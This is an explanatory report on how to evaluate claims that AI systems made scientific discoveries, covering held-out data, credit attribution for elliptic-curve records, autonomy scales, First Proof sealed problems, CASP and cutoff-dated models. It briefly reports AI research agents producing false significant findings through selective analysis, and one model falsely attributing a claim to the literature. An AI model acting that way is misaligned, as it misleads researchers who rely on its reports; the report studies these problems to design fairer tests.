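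In the simulated trials, a test based on this correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. The test needs hundreds of reruns for each finding and assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. It also misses more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in about 50% of the trials, compared with 79% for a test of employment chosen in advance.

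Testing on a fresh dataset is simpler than the replay method. The agent explores one dataset, and the researcher runs its chosen analysis, unchanged, on another. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new data with no effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the 5% expected from a valid test. If new data are not available, the researcher can set aside half of the data before the agent starts. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full sample has about a 51% chance in half of it. This loss is similar to that from the replay method, but no reruns are needed.

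When a study uses a language model to take measurements, such as labelling thousands of texts, a researcher can privately try many prompts before registering the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis and run it on the next model released, which serves as the fresh data.

New data protect against selection only if the researcher reports every attempt at confirmation. If a laboratory's agents produce 20 false findings and the laboratory tests each on new data at the 5% level, it will more likely than not "confirm" at least one.

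## How much of the discovery was the AI system's own work?

New data can confirm a finding, but they can't show whether the AI system or the people using it did the essential work. That work has several parts, and people can contribute to any of them.

| Contribution | Example of a person making it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A researcher decides which open conjectures to give a model |
| Supplying the key idea | A mathematician names the technique that turns out to work |
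| Steering | A user tells the model to drop one approach and try another |
| Building tools | A programmer writes the evaluator that scores AlphaEvolve's candidates |
| Discarding bad outputs | Mathematicians reject most of the 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier passed |
| Recognising a good output | A biologist picks one of an agent's 19 reports for a laboratory test |
| Checking the result | A specialist compares a Lean statement with the original problem |

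It is easy to overlook the work of sorting a model's outputs, because the finished result shows no trace of it. Suppose a model produces 100 equally plausible ideas, only one of them good, and an expert picks that one. Her choice supplies as much information as the answers to between six and seven yes-or-no questions (2^6.6 is about 100). If the announcement includes only the chosen idea, readers will assume that the model could tell which of its ideas was good.

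A few sentences can explain much of how people and an AI system divided the work. In *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026) state that they used Claude to review the literature, help write code, find numerical examples and referee their first draft, but that they had the main ideas before they started using language models. Their paper is therefore a human discovery with AI assistance. By contrast, OpenAI said that the model found the arguments for its ten results of August 2026, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Readers have to take both statements on trust, but both are specific enough that a run log or an old draft could contradict them.

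### The elliptic-curve records

The verdict on a discovery can change several times as people learn more about what humans contributed. This happened in 2026 with a record in number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. Drawing lines through a few of these points gives others. The rank of the curve is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to construct all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

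*An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026) describes the technique behind most of the earlier records. In 2006 Elkies found a K3 surface, a geometric object that slices into infinitely many elliptic curves, one for each value of a number t. Formulas in t give 17 independent points, so nearly every slice has rank at least 17. He then searched for slices with extra points. The slice at t = −9529/5471 has rank at least 28, the record until 2024, when it rose to 29. As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from this surface.

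Then two higher records appeared within four days.

| Date (2026) | What became public | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | A user called "ranksunbounded" posts a curve with 30 independent points | The record is real, but its origin is unknown |
| August 25 | Elkies writes that Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude, have not revealed their method, and have now reached 31 | Claude contributed, perhaps with a new method |
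| September 16 | A news article says that the two are experts on such curves and used a fairly simple prompt | Claude probably did much of the work on a problem that experts had chosen |
| October 15 | A mathematician says that the curves exploit earlier work by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun | At least part of the key idea came from people |

The first row comes from the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273*, which lists all 30 points. A computer can confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent, so nobody had to trust an anonymous user. The September article is Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, which also reports that the model was an internal version of Claude. The last row is second-hand, from theHigherGeometer, who quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, one of the two mathematicians who itemised their own use of Claude, as saying that somebody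 had to reverse engineer the curves to find this out.

Elkies had checked that neither curve was among the slices he describes. He and Lozano-Robledo can still both be right, because one can slice the same surface in more than one way and apply the technique to other surfaces.

It would also help to know whether Alpöge and Howell told Claude to use the technique or Claude chose it. Bischoff's phrase "relatively simple prompt" suggests that Claude chose it, but even a very short prompt can name a technique. If Claude chose it, Claude did most of the work after the choice of problem, using published human ideas as any mathematician would. If the prompt named it, Claude's part was closer to carrying out a search that experts had designed.

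Credit is easier to divide in another episode from that August. Elkies had never published his surface's equation, whose coefficients total about 800 digits, because he expected others to reconstruct it from his notes as a hard exercise. To his surprise, nobody did for almost 20 years, until Michael Rubinstein sent him an equation he had found with Claude and another model, Grok. Rubinstein had also located Elkies's curves of rank 27 and 28 on the surface, which confirmed the match. Elkies had supplied the surface and the clues, and Rubinstein, with the two models, reconstructed the equation.

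### Scales of autonomy

Announcements often use the word "autonomous" for work that was divided between people and an AI system. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Google DeepMind's Aletheia with producing the mathematical content of a paper "without any human intervention". But the research team had given Aletheia the task of calculating quantities called eigenweights. The description is fair only if it refers to the argument, not the choice of problem.

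Google DeepMind's February 2026 paper on autonomous mathematics research proposed rating a result's autonomy and significance separately, and publishing a record of the interaction between the people and the AI system. The company's Aletheia system found its new answers to Erdős problems with little help, but they were minor results. A single combined score could rank such an answer level with a major theorem for which a model did one small calculation. Readers need the record to check the ratings because the claimant usually assigns them.

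King likewise wants autonomy reported separately from scientific significance, and also from reliability, generality and scale. Several groups have proposed their own autonomy scales, and the same number can mean quite different things on each.

| Scale | What happens at level 4 |
|---|---|
| King (0 to 5) | The system forms its own questions and hypotheses, runs experiments and reports conclusions within a broad field that people have set |
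| *ZGCM-1* (1 to 5) | The system plans, carries out and revises work towards objectives that people have set |
| *The Agentic Researcher* (4 is the highest) | The researcher brings the idea and a plan, and regularly inspects and redirects the agent's work |

The third row, from *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes much more human help than the first. A claim of "level 4 autonomy" therefore means almost nothing without the name of the scale. *AutoResearch AI* focuses more on who has the authority to accept a result. On a scale from 0 to 4, it placed most of the field in May 2026 at levels 1 and 2, where the AI may do substantial work but people verify it.

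One rating for a whole project can also mislead. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an AI model for mathematics and search, the contributors rated the autonomy of AI in their own work at level 4 for running experiments and deploying the model, but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. An average of 3 would describe neither kind of work. The ratings are self-assessed, but rating each task separately is sensible, and the seven contributions listed earlier would be a reasonable set of tasks to rate for a discovery claim.

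### What would have happened without the AI system?

How much of the work an AI system did is a separate question from how much difference it made. A system can do all the work on a problem that an expert would have solved the same afternoon, or supply a single reference without which a project would have failed. Mossel therefore asks what the same researchers could have produced without the AI but with the same resources, including time and computing power. For example, a team that spent $100,000 on running a model could have spent it on conventional software or another researcher's salary.

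An early example concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but mathematicians have known since 1969 that seven are enough. Applying this method repeatedly to larger n × n matrices reduces the number of multiplications from about n³ to about n^2.81. In 2022 DeepMind trained a system called AlphaTensor to search for more savings of this kind, and for several sizes of matrix it found algorithms that use fewer multiplications than the best previously known. Mossel recounts that Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon found that standard search methods could produce some of the same algorithms.

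Their work showed that AI was not strictly necessary for those algorithms. Mossel goes further and lists the episode among cases that illustrate the danger of mistaking retrieval for novelty, but an algorithm is still new if nobody had found it before, even if an ordinary program could have. The later search also doesn't show that somebody would have found the algorithms in 2022 without AlphaTensor. Mathematicians had been looking for decades, and people search harder once they know a better answer exists. A later search may even start from the AI's answer, and then it can't serve as a baseline because it builds on the AI's work. A fair baseline would use only what people knew before the AI result, with the same computing budget, and would report how many of the algorithms it failed to find.

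AlphaTensor could search for only one kind of object, so it could be compared with a conventional program. Language models have since proved major theorems, and no conventional program can write such proofs. The natural baseline is mathematicians working without AI, but they are becoming hard to find. For instance, Buckmaster and Alpöge's parallel work on fluid equations can't serve as a baseline for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because they also used AI models.

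The elliptic-curve records come closer to having a baseline, because the people who had developed the technique were still using it. theHigherGeometer reported that by October 17 Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, less than two months after the curve of rank 31. The record table's entry, *Rank >= 32* (2026), names the three but not their tools, so they may have used AI.

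Costa and Lozano-Robledo also date a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun to 2025, before Alpöge and Howell's. The date may be a mistake, since the published record was still 29 at the time. But Elkies calls Alpöge and Howell's curve the first *published* one of rank 30, which would make sense if he and Klagsbrun had kept theirs private. If so, they had already reached rank 30 without Anthropic's internal model, and the model's contribution was to raise the record from 30 to 31.

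### An experiment to measure the contribution

Evaluators could measure the AI system's average contribution by assigning problems at random. Specialists who are not taking part would collect open problems and pair them by subject and difficulty. For each pair, a coin toss would decide which problem goes to a team with the AI system and which to a team without it. Both teams would get the same hours and budget, and they would alternate in using the AI system from pair to pair so that one strong team could not distort the comparison. Reviewers would grade the answers without knowing which team had used the AI system, and the organisers would count every unsolved problem as a failure.

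A third set of problems should go to the AI system alone. If teams without AI solve 10% of their problems, the AI system alone solves 15%, and teams with AI solve 30%, then the combined success rate is 20 percentage points higher than the teams' own rate and 15 points higher than the AI system's. These gains total 35 points, more than the 30% that teams with AI solve, so no single percentage correctly describes how much of the work the AI did.

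Economists sometimes divide joint results like this with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The AI system adds 15 or 20 points, for an average of 17.5, and the team adds 10 or 15, for an average of 12.5. This gives the AI system a 58% share. The method is only a convention, but it is useful for comparing one model or field with another.

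To have the usual 80% chance of a significant result, an experiment would need about 60 problems on each side to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, and nearly 700 on each side to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent about 100 hours on each idea. At that rate, the 120 problems needed to detect the larger rise would take 12,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. A company that runs thousands of AI agents could afford that, though the experiment would have to finish before newer models made the result obsolete.

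Keeping the comparison group from using AI would be harder. Some people would cheat, which would make the AI system's contribution look smaller than it is. Others might have used AI for so long that they now work more slowly without it than they once did, which would make the contribution look larger. The result would also be an average over many problems, so it could not show who deserves credit for a particular theorem.

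### Does a discoverer have to understand the discovery?

Some philosophers hold that an AI system can't discover anything, however much of the work it does. Duede and Friedman call this position Cognitivist in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. On this view, a discoverer needs mental capacities such as competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the subject.

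Two finds show why this view is appealing. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, which archaeologists later identified. In 2004, palaeontologists in the Canadian Arctic found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, after years of searching for one. Most people would say that only the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery, and competence explains the difference. An AI system would then resemble the farmers, because nobody can tell whether its output reflects competence or an accident of its training data.

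Duede and Friedman reply with the example of pulsars. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed an odd, regular signal in the charts from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say whether it fitted any theory, but she kept collecting data and took it to her colleague Antony Hewish. Others later explained the signal's importance to her. If discovery required the competence to explain a find, she would not have discovered pulsars, a conclusion Duede and Friedman call absurd.

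They propose instead that discovery means successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge. Some discoveries reveal a gap by finding something unexpected, as Bell Burnell's did. Others bridge a gap by solving a well-defined problem that nobody could solve before, such as predicting how proteins fold. An AI system can do either, regardless of what it understands.

The pulsar example is not enough to support the gap account. Bell Burnell lacked a theory of the signal, but she knew the charts well enough to notice that it was different, and a passer-by would probably have missed it. So the example shows only that a competent person can make a discovery without fully understanding it. The farmers are also a problem for the gap account, since they too exposed something unexpected. A defender could answer that, unlike Bell Burnell, they did not investigate further, but then discovery requires more than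 exposing a gap.

Suppose that an AI system proves a famous conjecture in Lean. Specialists confirm that the formal statement is right, but the proof runs to millions of lines and no human can explain why it works. (Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is that long, though mathematicians already understood an earlier proof.) If the system doesn't understand it either, then on the Cognitivist view nobody has discovered the theorem, even though everyone can safely use it. If a mathematician works out the argument five years later, she becomes the discoverer of a theorem her colleagues have already been relying on.

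On Duede and Friedman's view, the system made the discovery when it found the proof, because it bridged a well-defined gap. This is the more natural description, but the proof showed only that the conjecture was true, and mathematicians also wanted to know why. The mathematician who explains the proof five years later closes this second gap and makes a second discovery, possibly a more useful one. On this account, understanding is valuable, as the Cognitivist view rightly holds, but not every discovery requires it.

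An evaluator can use a run log to check whether the system or a person produced the decisive step of a proof, without settling the dispute over whether the system understood that step.

### Credit and authorship

Who made a discovery is also a different question from who should get credit for it. The Nobel Prize for pulsars went to Hewish, not Bell Burnell, though few people doubt that she discovered them. Duede and Friedman stress that an AI system could make a discovery without being a scientist or a candidate for prizes.

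Public accounts of the rank-31 curve differ on who gets the credit. Andrej Dujella's table of records, *Rank >= 31* (2026), lists only "Alpöge - Howell". Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* labels its problem, which asked for rank 30, "Solved (human + AI)" and credits both curves to Claude, with Alpöge and Howell. Bischoff's headline gives the record to AI alone. All three describe the same events, so none is good evidence of who did what. Tables of records traditionally name people, whatever software they used, and headlines about AI attract more readers.

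Companies have their own reasons to credit the system with a discovery. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* observes that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. In Anthropic's enzyme search, agents proposed the candidates and human scientists tested them. Lozano-Robledo's complaint about the elliptic curves concerned Elkies and Klagsbrun, the earlier mathematicians whose technique the search had used. They would deserve a citation even if Claude had found and applied the technique without guidance.

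Authorship also carries responsibility for errors. The mathematicians who met at Harvard held that authors should understand their papers in detail. If an AI system discovered a theorem whose proof no human understands, a journal that followed this rule would have nobody to name as the paper's author.

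## Which tests prevent leakage and selection in advance?

Disputes such as those over the elliptic curves and the Navier–Stokes proof are hard to settle because outsiders have to work backwards from an announcement. Evaluators can avoid much of this by fixing the question, the number of attempts and the scoring before anyone knows the result. Preregistration follows the same principle, but it is of little use if the AI system has already been exposed to the answer, so evaluators also have to guard against leakage.

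Adamczewski and Bloom fixed all three in advance for their 68 open Erdős problems. They observe that such a controlled test addresses unreported failures, undisclosed costs and hidden human guidance, but not leakage from earlier literature. Failures on open problems are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows which of the 68 are within reach. A score of zero could mean that the model is weak or the problems are nearly impossible.

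### Sealed problems

A sealed problem is one that somebody has solved without publishing the answer or showing it to any AI system. Using such problems reduces both leakage and selection. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) presented ten of them from their own research. Most were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The eleven organisers published the questions with encrypted answers on February 5, 2026, and released the readable answers at the end of February 13. Encryption kept the answers secret and prevented the organisers from changing them. AI systems could search the internet freely, since the answers were not supposed to be there.

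Three of the ten problems were more exposed to leakage than the organisers had intended. Martin Hairer had once posted a short proof sketch for question 1 on his homepage. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024, and the author of question 10 later found the main idea of an AI-written solution in an older paper. When the organisers tried the questions on public models, the only correct answers were to questions 9 and 10 (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Both questions had a close precedent, but a precedent was not always enough, since no model could fill in Hairer's sketch.

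Anyone could enter, and the organisers did not grade the entries. The two best-known came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both assessed their own proofs with help from outside experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that five of an unreleased model's ten answers were probably correct. The company initially counted six, but withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the official commentary. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

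*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, working without human help, answered six of ten problems and gave no answer to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged all six answers correct, but that score counts the better of two runs on each problem. One version of Aletheia solved four problems and the other solved five, so choosing between their answers afterwards added one or two to the score. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for problem 8. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed on whether the sketchy steps needed more than minor revisions.

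The organisers tightened the rules for the later rounds.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Attempts | Entrants decided | One run of up to 24 hours | One run of up to 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per solution, who did not know which system wrote it | About 30 referees, who did not know which system wrote each solution |
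| Best result | 6 of 10, by Google DeepMind's count | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Single query to an OpenAI model | No official grade | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round. The organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account and published the code, logs, costs and referee reports. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections the referee would trust a specialist to make without a second review. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several commercial models many times and checks their work.

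Because the set of problems was fixed in advance, these tests also give a cost per solved problem that includes failed attempts. In June, ProofCouncil solved six problems for a total of about $3,190, or $530 each. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved five for $117, or $23 each. First Proof (2026), the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that by October the totals had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about $210 and $5 per solved problem.

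Even careful rules can leave it unclear whether a crash counts as a failure, so a protocol should state this in advance. According to the October announcement, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the June referees had passed six. ProofCouncil had produced no answer to another problem because OpenAI's servers returned errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that one.

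Grading remained difficult too. The contributors of June's problem 8 had estimated a 40–50% chance that an AI system would manage the hardest step, and no system passed. One answer relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a long time on it, thought it was probably true, and debated whether to reject the answer or request major revisions.

*What ten problems can show*

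If a system solves 5 of 10 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. For 7 of 10 it runs from 40% to 89%, so the improvement in OpenAI's single-query score between June and October could be due to chance. For ProofCouncil's 9 of 10 it runs from 60% to 98%. For a system that solves half its problems, narrowing the interval to between 40% and 60% would take about 96 problems, or nearly ten rounds. Such problems are scarce because a typical mathematician produces only a few a year, and each can be used only once.

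These intervals also assume that the problems are a random sample of research problems, which they are not. Before the June round, contributors tried their problems on several leading models, and no model solved any of the ten problems chosen. This makes the set harder than a mathematician's ordinary work, and probably harder in each round as the screening models improve. Comparing scores from different rounds may therefore understate progress.

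A sealed answer can also be close to published ideas. *Mathematics in the age of AI (2026)* describes First Proof as an assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics", but June's problem 2 was a new version of a theorem whose proof the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently published. Schwartz wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof, and some reused his labels without citing him. Because Schwartz recorded his expectations in advance, readers can tell that the systems adapted a known argument rather than finding a new one. On problem 5, however, ProofCouncil found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

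First Proof tests only public models, and its organisers turned down offers to test unreleased ones before the June round, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Other mathematicians can therefore use the tested systems, but the restriction excludes the internal models behind many of the largest discovery claims. The organisers also have no test for whether an AI system can pose good questions or invent useful concepts, which they consider at least as important as proving theorems.

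### Predictions made before the answer is known

Since 1994, biologists have tested predictions against unpublished results in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

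DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. The result was unusually credible because the contest's design prevented DeepMind from choosing the proteins, leaving out bad predictions, changing the scoring or training on the answers. Its rivals had also worked on the same proteins. Biologists now use AlphaFold routinely, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

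CASP uses proteins that biologists are still trying to understand, unlike the held-out test of Kim and colleagues' enzyme predictions. But CASP tests only predictions of a protein's shape, so a high score does not show that a system can predict what the protein does in the cell.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict experimental results more generally, as *SciPredict (2026)* does for the natural sciences. Such tests should separate published experiments from unpublished ones, both because of leakage and because publication favors positive results. A program that always predicted "the hypothesis will be supported" would score 96% on the standard psychology papers that Scheel and colleagues examined, but only 44% on the registered reports.

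A good test would score the model separately on three sets of experiments: those published before its training cutoff, those published after it, and those completed but never published. If the first score were much higher than the second, leakage would be a likely explanation. If the second were much higher than the third, the model might have learned which results journals tend to publish.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data (2026)* used materials and genomics results from after the models' training cutoffs, and counted only exact matches. Its theory links discovery to hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence. If five statements look equally plausible given everything a model has learned, and only one is true, a model that guesses will on average make four false statements for each true one. A test that counts only correct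 guesses would reward a model for guessing constantly. For this reason, First Proof introduced negative scores in October, so that a system scores higher for leaving a problem blank than for submitting a wrong proof.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects (2026)*, a paper on simulated participants, notes that language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects. It suggests that laboratories should routinely publish a model's predictions beside the human results, so that researchers can learn how far to trust the model. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects (2026)* argues that realistic simulated answers are not enough to show that a model can estimate an effect. Suppose real participants score 50 without a treatment and 52 with it, while simulated ones score 50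 and 56. The overall averages, 51 and 53, are close, but the simulated effect is three times the real one.

### Models that know nothing after a chosen year

Historical discoveries supply many important questions with known answers, which can be used to test a model that has not read those answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps? (2026)* suggests giving such a model the observations of the time and some consistency requirements, and cites the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt.

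In one such experiment, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a small model on about 22 billion words, mostly from before 1900. Given the results of experiments on light, the model once concluded that light must consist of separate parts, which resembles an idea from quantum theory. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. The conclusion about light is weak evidence of a rediscovery, because Newton had argued in the early 1700s that light consists of particles, and the model could easily have picked up the idea from him or his followers.

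Several larger models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX (2026)*, which introduces a model trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists some of them. TypewriterLM has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. All are much smaller than today's leading models, which train on trillions of tokens, far more text than people wrote before 1913. If a model with an early cutoff fails to find relativity, it may simply be too small.

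*Three ways the test can go wrong*

Misdated documents are the most obvious danger. A library may list a book under 1905 although the scanned copy is a 1960 reprint with a modern introduction. If one token in 10,000 of TypewriterLM's training text came from such a source, that would be 5.4 million tokens of later material, or around 40 long books. Another model with a historical cutoff, talkie, was meant to have no information from after 1930, yet Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that it had learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt became president in 1933.

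*A Language Model from 1913 (2026)* describes how TypewriterLM's developers checked for leakage. They collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measured how improbable a description of each was under the model, and tested the model with questions about them. The descriptions became more improbable around the model's cutoff, as they should. But a modern AI model had chosen the events, which favours those that are famous today, and the check might miss a leaked footnote about physics. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff can also come from a modern account of it, which might include later ideas.

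Hints in the question are harder to remove because the person writing it knows the answer. In 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and some suspected that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. General relativity explains the shift. A tester who includes Mercury in a short list of facts about gravity has picked the important anomaly out of many, and a tester who asks for a new theory of gravity has revealed that the old one needs replacing.

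However, a model can fail even with a strong hint. The novelist Robin Sloan asked talkie whether there was any connection between electric circuits and George Boole's logic. Claude Shannon made that connection famous in the late 1930s, and it underlies the design of digital computers. Although the question mentioned both circuits and Boole's logic, talkie answered that there was no connection. Sloan notes that the test was not fair, because talkie had not been trained to work through a problem at length.

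Hindsight also affects which discovery the tester chooses. Testers choose relativity because we now know that it was correct and that a person could reach it from the evidence of the time. Scientists in 1911 had thousands of other open questions, many of which led nowhere. If a model proposed 500 bold theories and one resembled relativity, a tester who read only that one would greatly overrate the model. A fairer test would take questions from surveys that scientists wrote at the time, include some that are still unsolved, limit the number of answers, and count the false theories.

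Researchers can avoid the problem of misdated documents by testing models in an invented world. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration? (2026)*, models explored a simulated environment in which some physical laws had been changed. To succeed, a model had to state the altered laws correctly and support them with evidence from its own exploration, as judged by another language model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of cases, and ten other models never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct laws just as often, but never with sufficient evidence, which a test that checked only the final answer would have missed. The models could not have learned the altered laws from older texts, but the world's designers still had to decide what kind of law a model could find there.

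### Answers fixed by experimental records

Real biological data are messier than simulated data, and experts often disagree about what they mean. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test that avoids this disagreement by asking about facts the experimenters had recorded. For example, a model receives gene activity data and has to say which gene the experimenters had switched off, or which virus a patient had. A separate laboratory test had identified the virus, so the answer does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the data.

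Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark has 99 questions. Up to five specialists tried each question; 76 were solved by at least one of them, and 23 by none. Anthropic gave each of its models five attempts at every question. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 82.6% on the 76 solved questions and 29.6% on the other 23.

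The second figure exaggerates the model's advantage over specialists because of how Anthropic sorted the questions. Suppose every specialist had a 25% chance of solving each question. Five specialists would all fail on about 24% of them (0.75^5), or roughly 23 of the 99. A sixth specialist would still solve a quarter of those 23, which is close to the model's 30%. The first figure would then be more impressive, since one specialist would solve only about a third of the other 76 questions. Real questions vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. To compare the model with individual people, readers need the average score of a single specialist on all 99 questions.

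Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each question five times. Among the questions it solved at least once, it succeeded in at least four attempts on 86% of those that people had also solved, but on only 44% of those that people had not. A single attempt at one of the harder questions could therefore easily be misleading.

Real datasets can also leak answers. The models could search public databases, and a dataset's public record may contain the answer to the question. CompBioBench, a similar test from Genentech and Roche, scrambles or removes labels that would reveal answers in its real datasets. Evaluators should do the same and check the run logs for look-ups. Even without leakage, the test would measure whether a system can recover something that somebody already knows, which is necessary for many discoveries but is not itself a discovery.

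### A protocol for a laboratory claim

For a laboratory claim, the best protection against leakage is to ask about experiments nobody has done. Suppose a company says its AI system can find approved drugs that protect liver cells from a certain poison. The following protocol would test that claim.

1. **Register the hypotheses.** The AI system and a team of specialists each choose 100 drugs from the same library of 2,000. Each side has a budget of $20,000, which it can spend on computing or working time, and both lodge their lists with a public registry by the same date. The registered criterion is that a drug must raise the cells' survival by at least 20 percentage points.
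2. **Remove known answers.** Reviewers search the literature for each drug without knowing which side chose it. They replace any drug that already has a published effect with one from a registered reserve list.
3. **Draw the tests at random.** A statistician draws 60 drugs from each list, and another 40 from the rest of the library to show how often an arbitrary drug works.
4. **Blind the laboratories.** A coordinator relabels all 160 samples, and two outside laboratories test every one in random order. A drug counts as a success only if it meets the criterion in both.
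5. **Publish everything.** The laboratories send their measurements directly to the registry, which releases all of them on a date fixed in advance.

The random draw prevents the company from choosing which drugs to test. If 18 of 60 tests succeeded for the AI system and 6 of 60 for the specialists, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34. That would be good evidence that the AI system made better choices, but only a rough measure of how much better.

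Requiring two laboratories to confirm each result reduces false alarms. If each laboratory wrongly passes 5% of useless drugs, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 0.25%. Among 160 useless drugs, that is an average of 0.4 false successes instead of 8. However, if each laboratory detects 80% of real effects, both will confirm only 64%. For both to confirm 81%, each would need to detect about 90%, which requires more repeat measurements and costs more.

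The costs below rest on assumed prices, including $500 for each laboratory to test one drug.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The AI system's budget | $20,000 |
| The specialists' budget | $20,000 |
| Literature checks on 200 drugs, at two hours each and $100 an hour | $40,000 |
| 160 drugs tested in two laboratories | $160,000 |
| Coordination and statistics | $50,000 |
| Total | $290,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford this, but many academic groups could not. The total cost depends mostly on the price of each laboratory test. If each test used animals and cost $20,000, the laboratory work alone would cost $6.4 million. A cheaper plan would be to test all 160 drugs in cells and only the successes in animals, with the rule for moving to animal tests fixed in advance.

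The protocol would miss some discoveries. If one of the AI system's 100 hypotheses were a real breakthrough, the draw would have a 40% chance of leaving it out. The company could name five favourites in advance for the laboratories to test whether or not they are drawn, and report their results separately from the random sample. The literature check would miss another group's unpublished finding, such as one that a biologist had typed into a chatbot.

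The larger problem is that this protocol misses discoveries nobody could have listed in advance. Bell Burnell was not looking for pulsars, and an Anthropic agent came across the ART enzyme system while pursuing a tangent. A system that noticed something equally strange while choosing its 100 drugs would earn no credit for it. The system could register the observation as a new hypothesis, which outside laboratories would then test on new samples.

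## What should be disclosed when a discovery is announced?

Few discovery claims come from tests arranged in advance. Usually a company or research group gets a result, checks it and announces it, and outsiders have to judge the claim from whatever record comes with the announcement. In 2026, mathematicians began to specify what that record should contain.

### The Advisory Group's list

The most detailed specification comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.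 He concedes that AI companies can ignore their advice.

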